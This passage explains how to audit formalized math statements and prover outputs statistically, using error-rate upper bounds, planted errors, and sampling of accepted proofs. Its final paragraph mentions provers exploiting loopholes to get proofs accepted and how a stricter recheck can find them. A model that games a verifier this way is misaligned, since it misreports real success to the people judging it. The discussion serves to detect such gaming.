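The frozen set from Formal Conjectures is a real example, because the team drew its 100 statements at random. Three were weaker than intended, which gives an upper limit of 7.6% on the rate of such errors in the collection's other statements. Fourteen were unfaithful in some way, which gives an upper limit of about 21% for unfaithful statements of every kind. Neither limit applies to the open problems, which the team left out of the draw, and 43 of the 100 statements were only tests and library lemmas.

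These limits assume that readers catch every error. The Formal Conjectures team calls its 14 a lower bound, and the experts who reviewed FormalMATH missed at least two faulty problems. An auditor can measure the share of errors that readers catch by secretly adding statements with known errors to the sample. If readers catch 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and find three real ones among 300 statements, the limit rises from 2.6% to about 3.2%. At that limit, a training set of two million statements could contain up to 64,000 wrong ones.

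To judge what a prover has learned, the auditor should sample the accepted proofs and read the statement that goes with each one. In the earlier invented example, 10% of all statements were flawed, but 31% of the solved ones were, so a sample of the full set would have understated the rate among solved statements by about two-thirds.

Random samples often miss rare exploits. If one accepted proof in 10,000 uses a loophole, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none, although a set of two million would contain about 200. A computer can recheck every accepted proof with a stricter filter to look for these exploits, so the readers can concentrate on the statements. If the readers also check suspicious proofs outside the sample, any errors they find there should not count toward the estimated error rate, because those proofs were not chosen at random.
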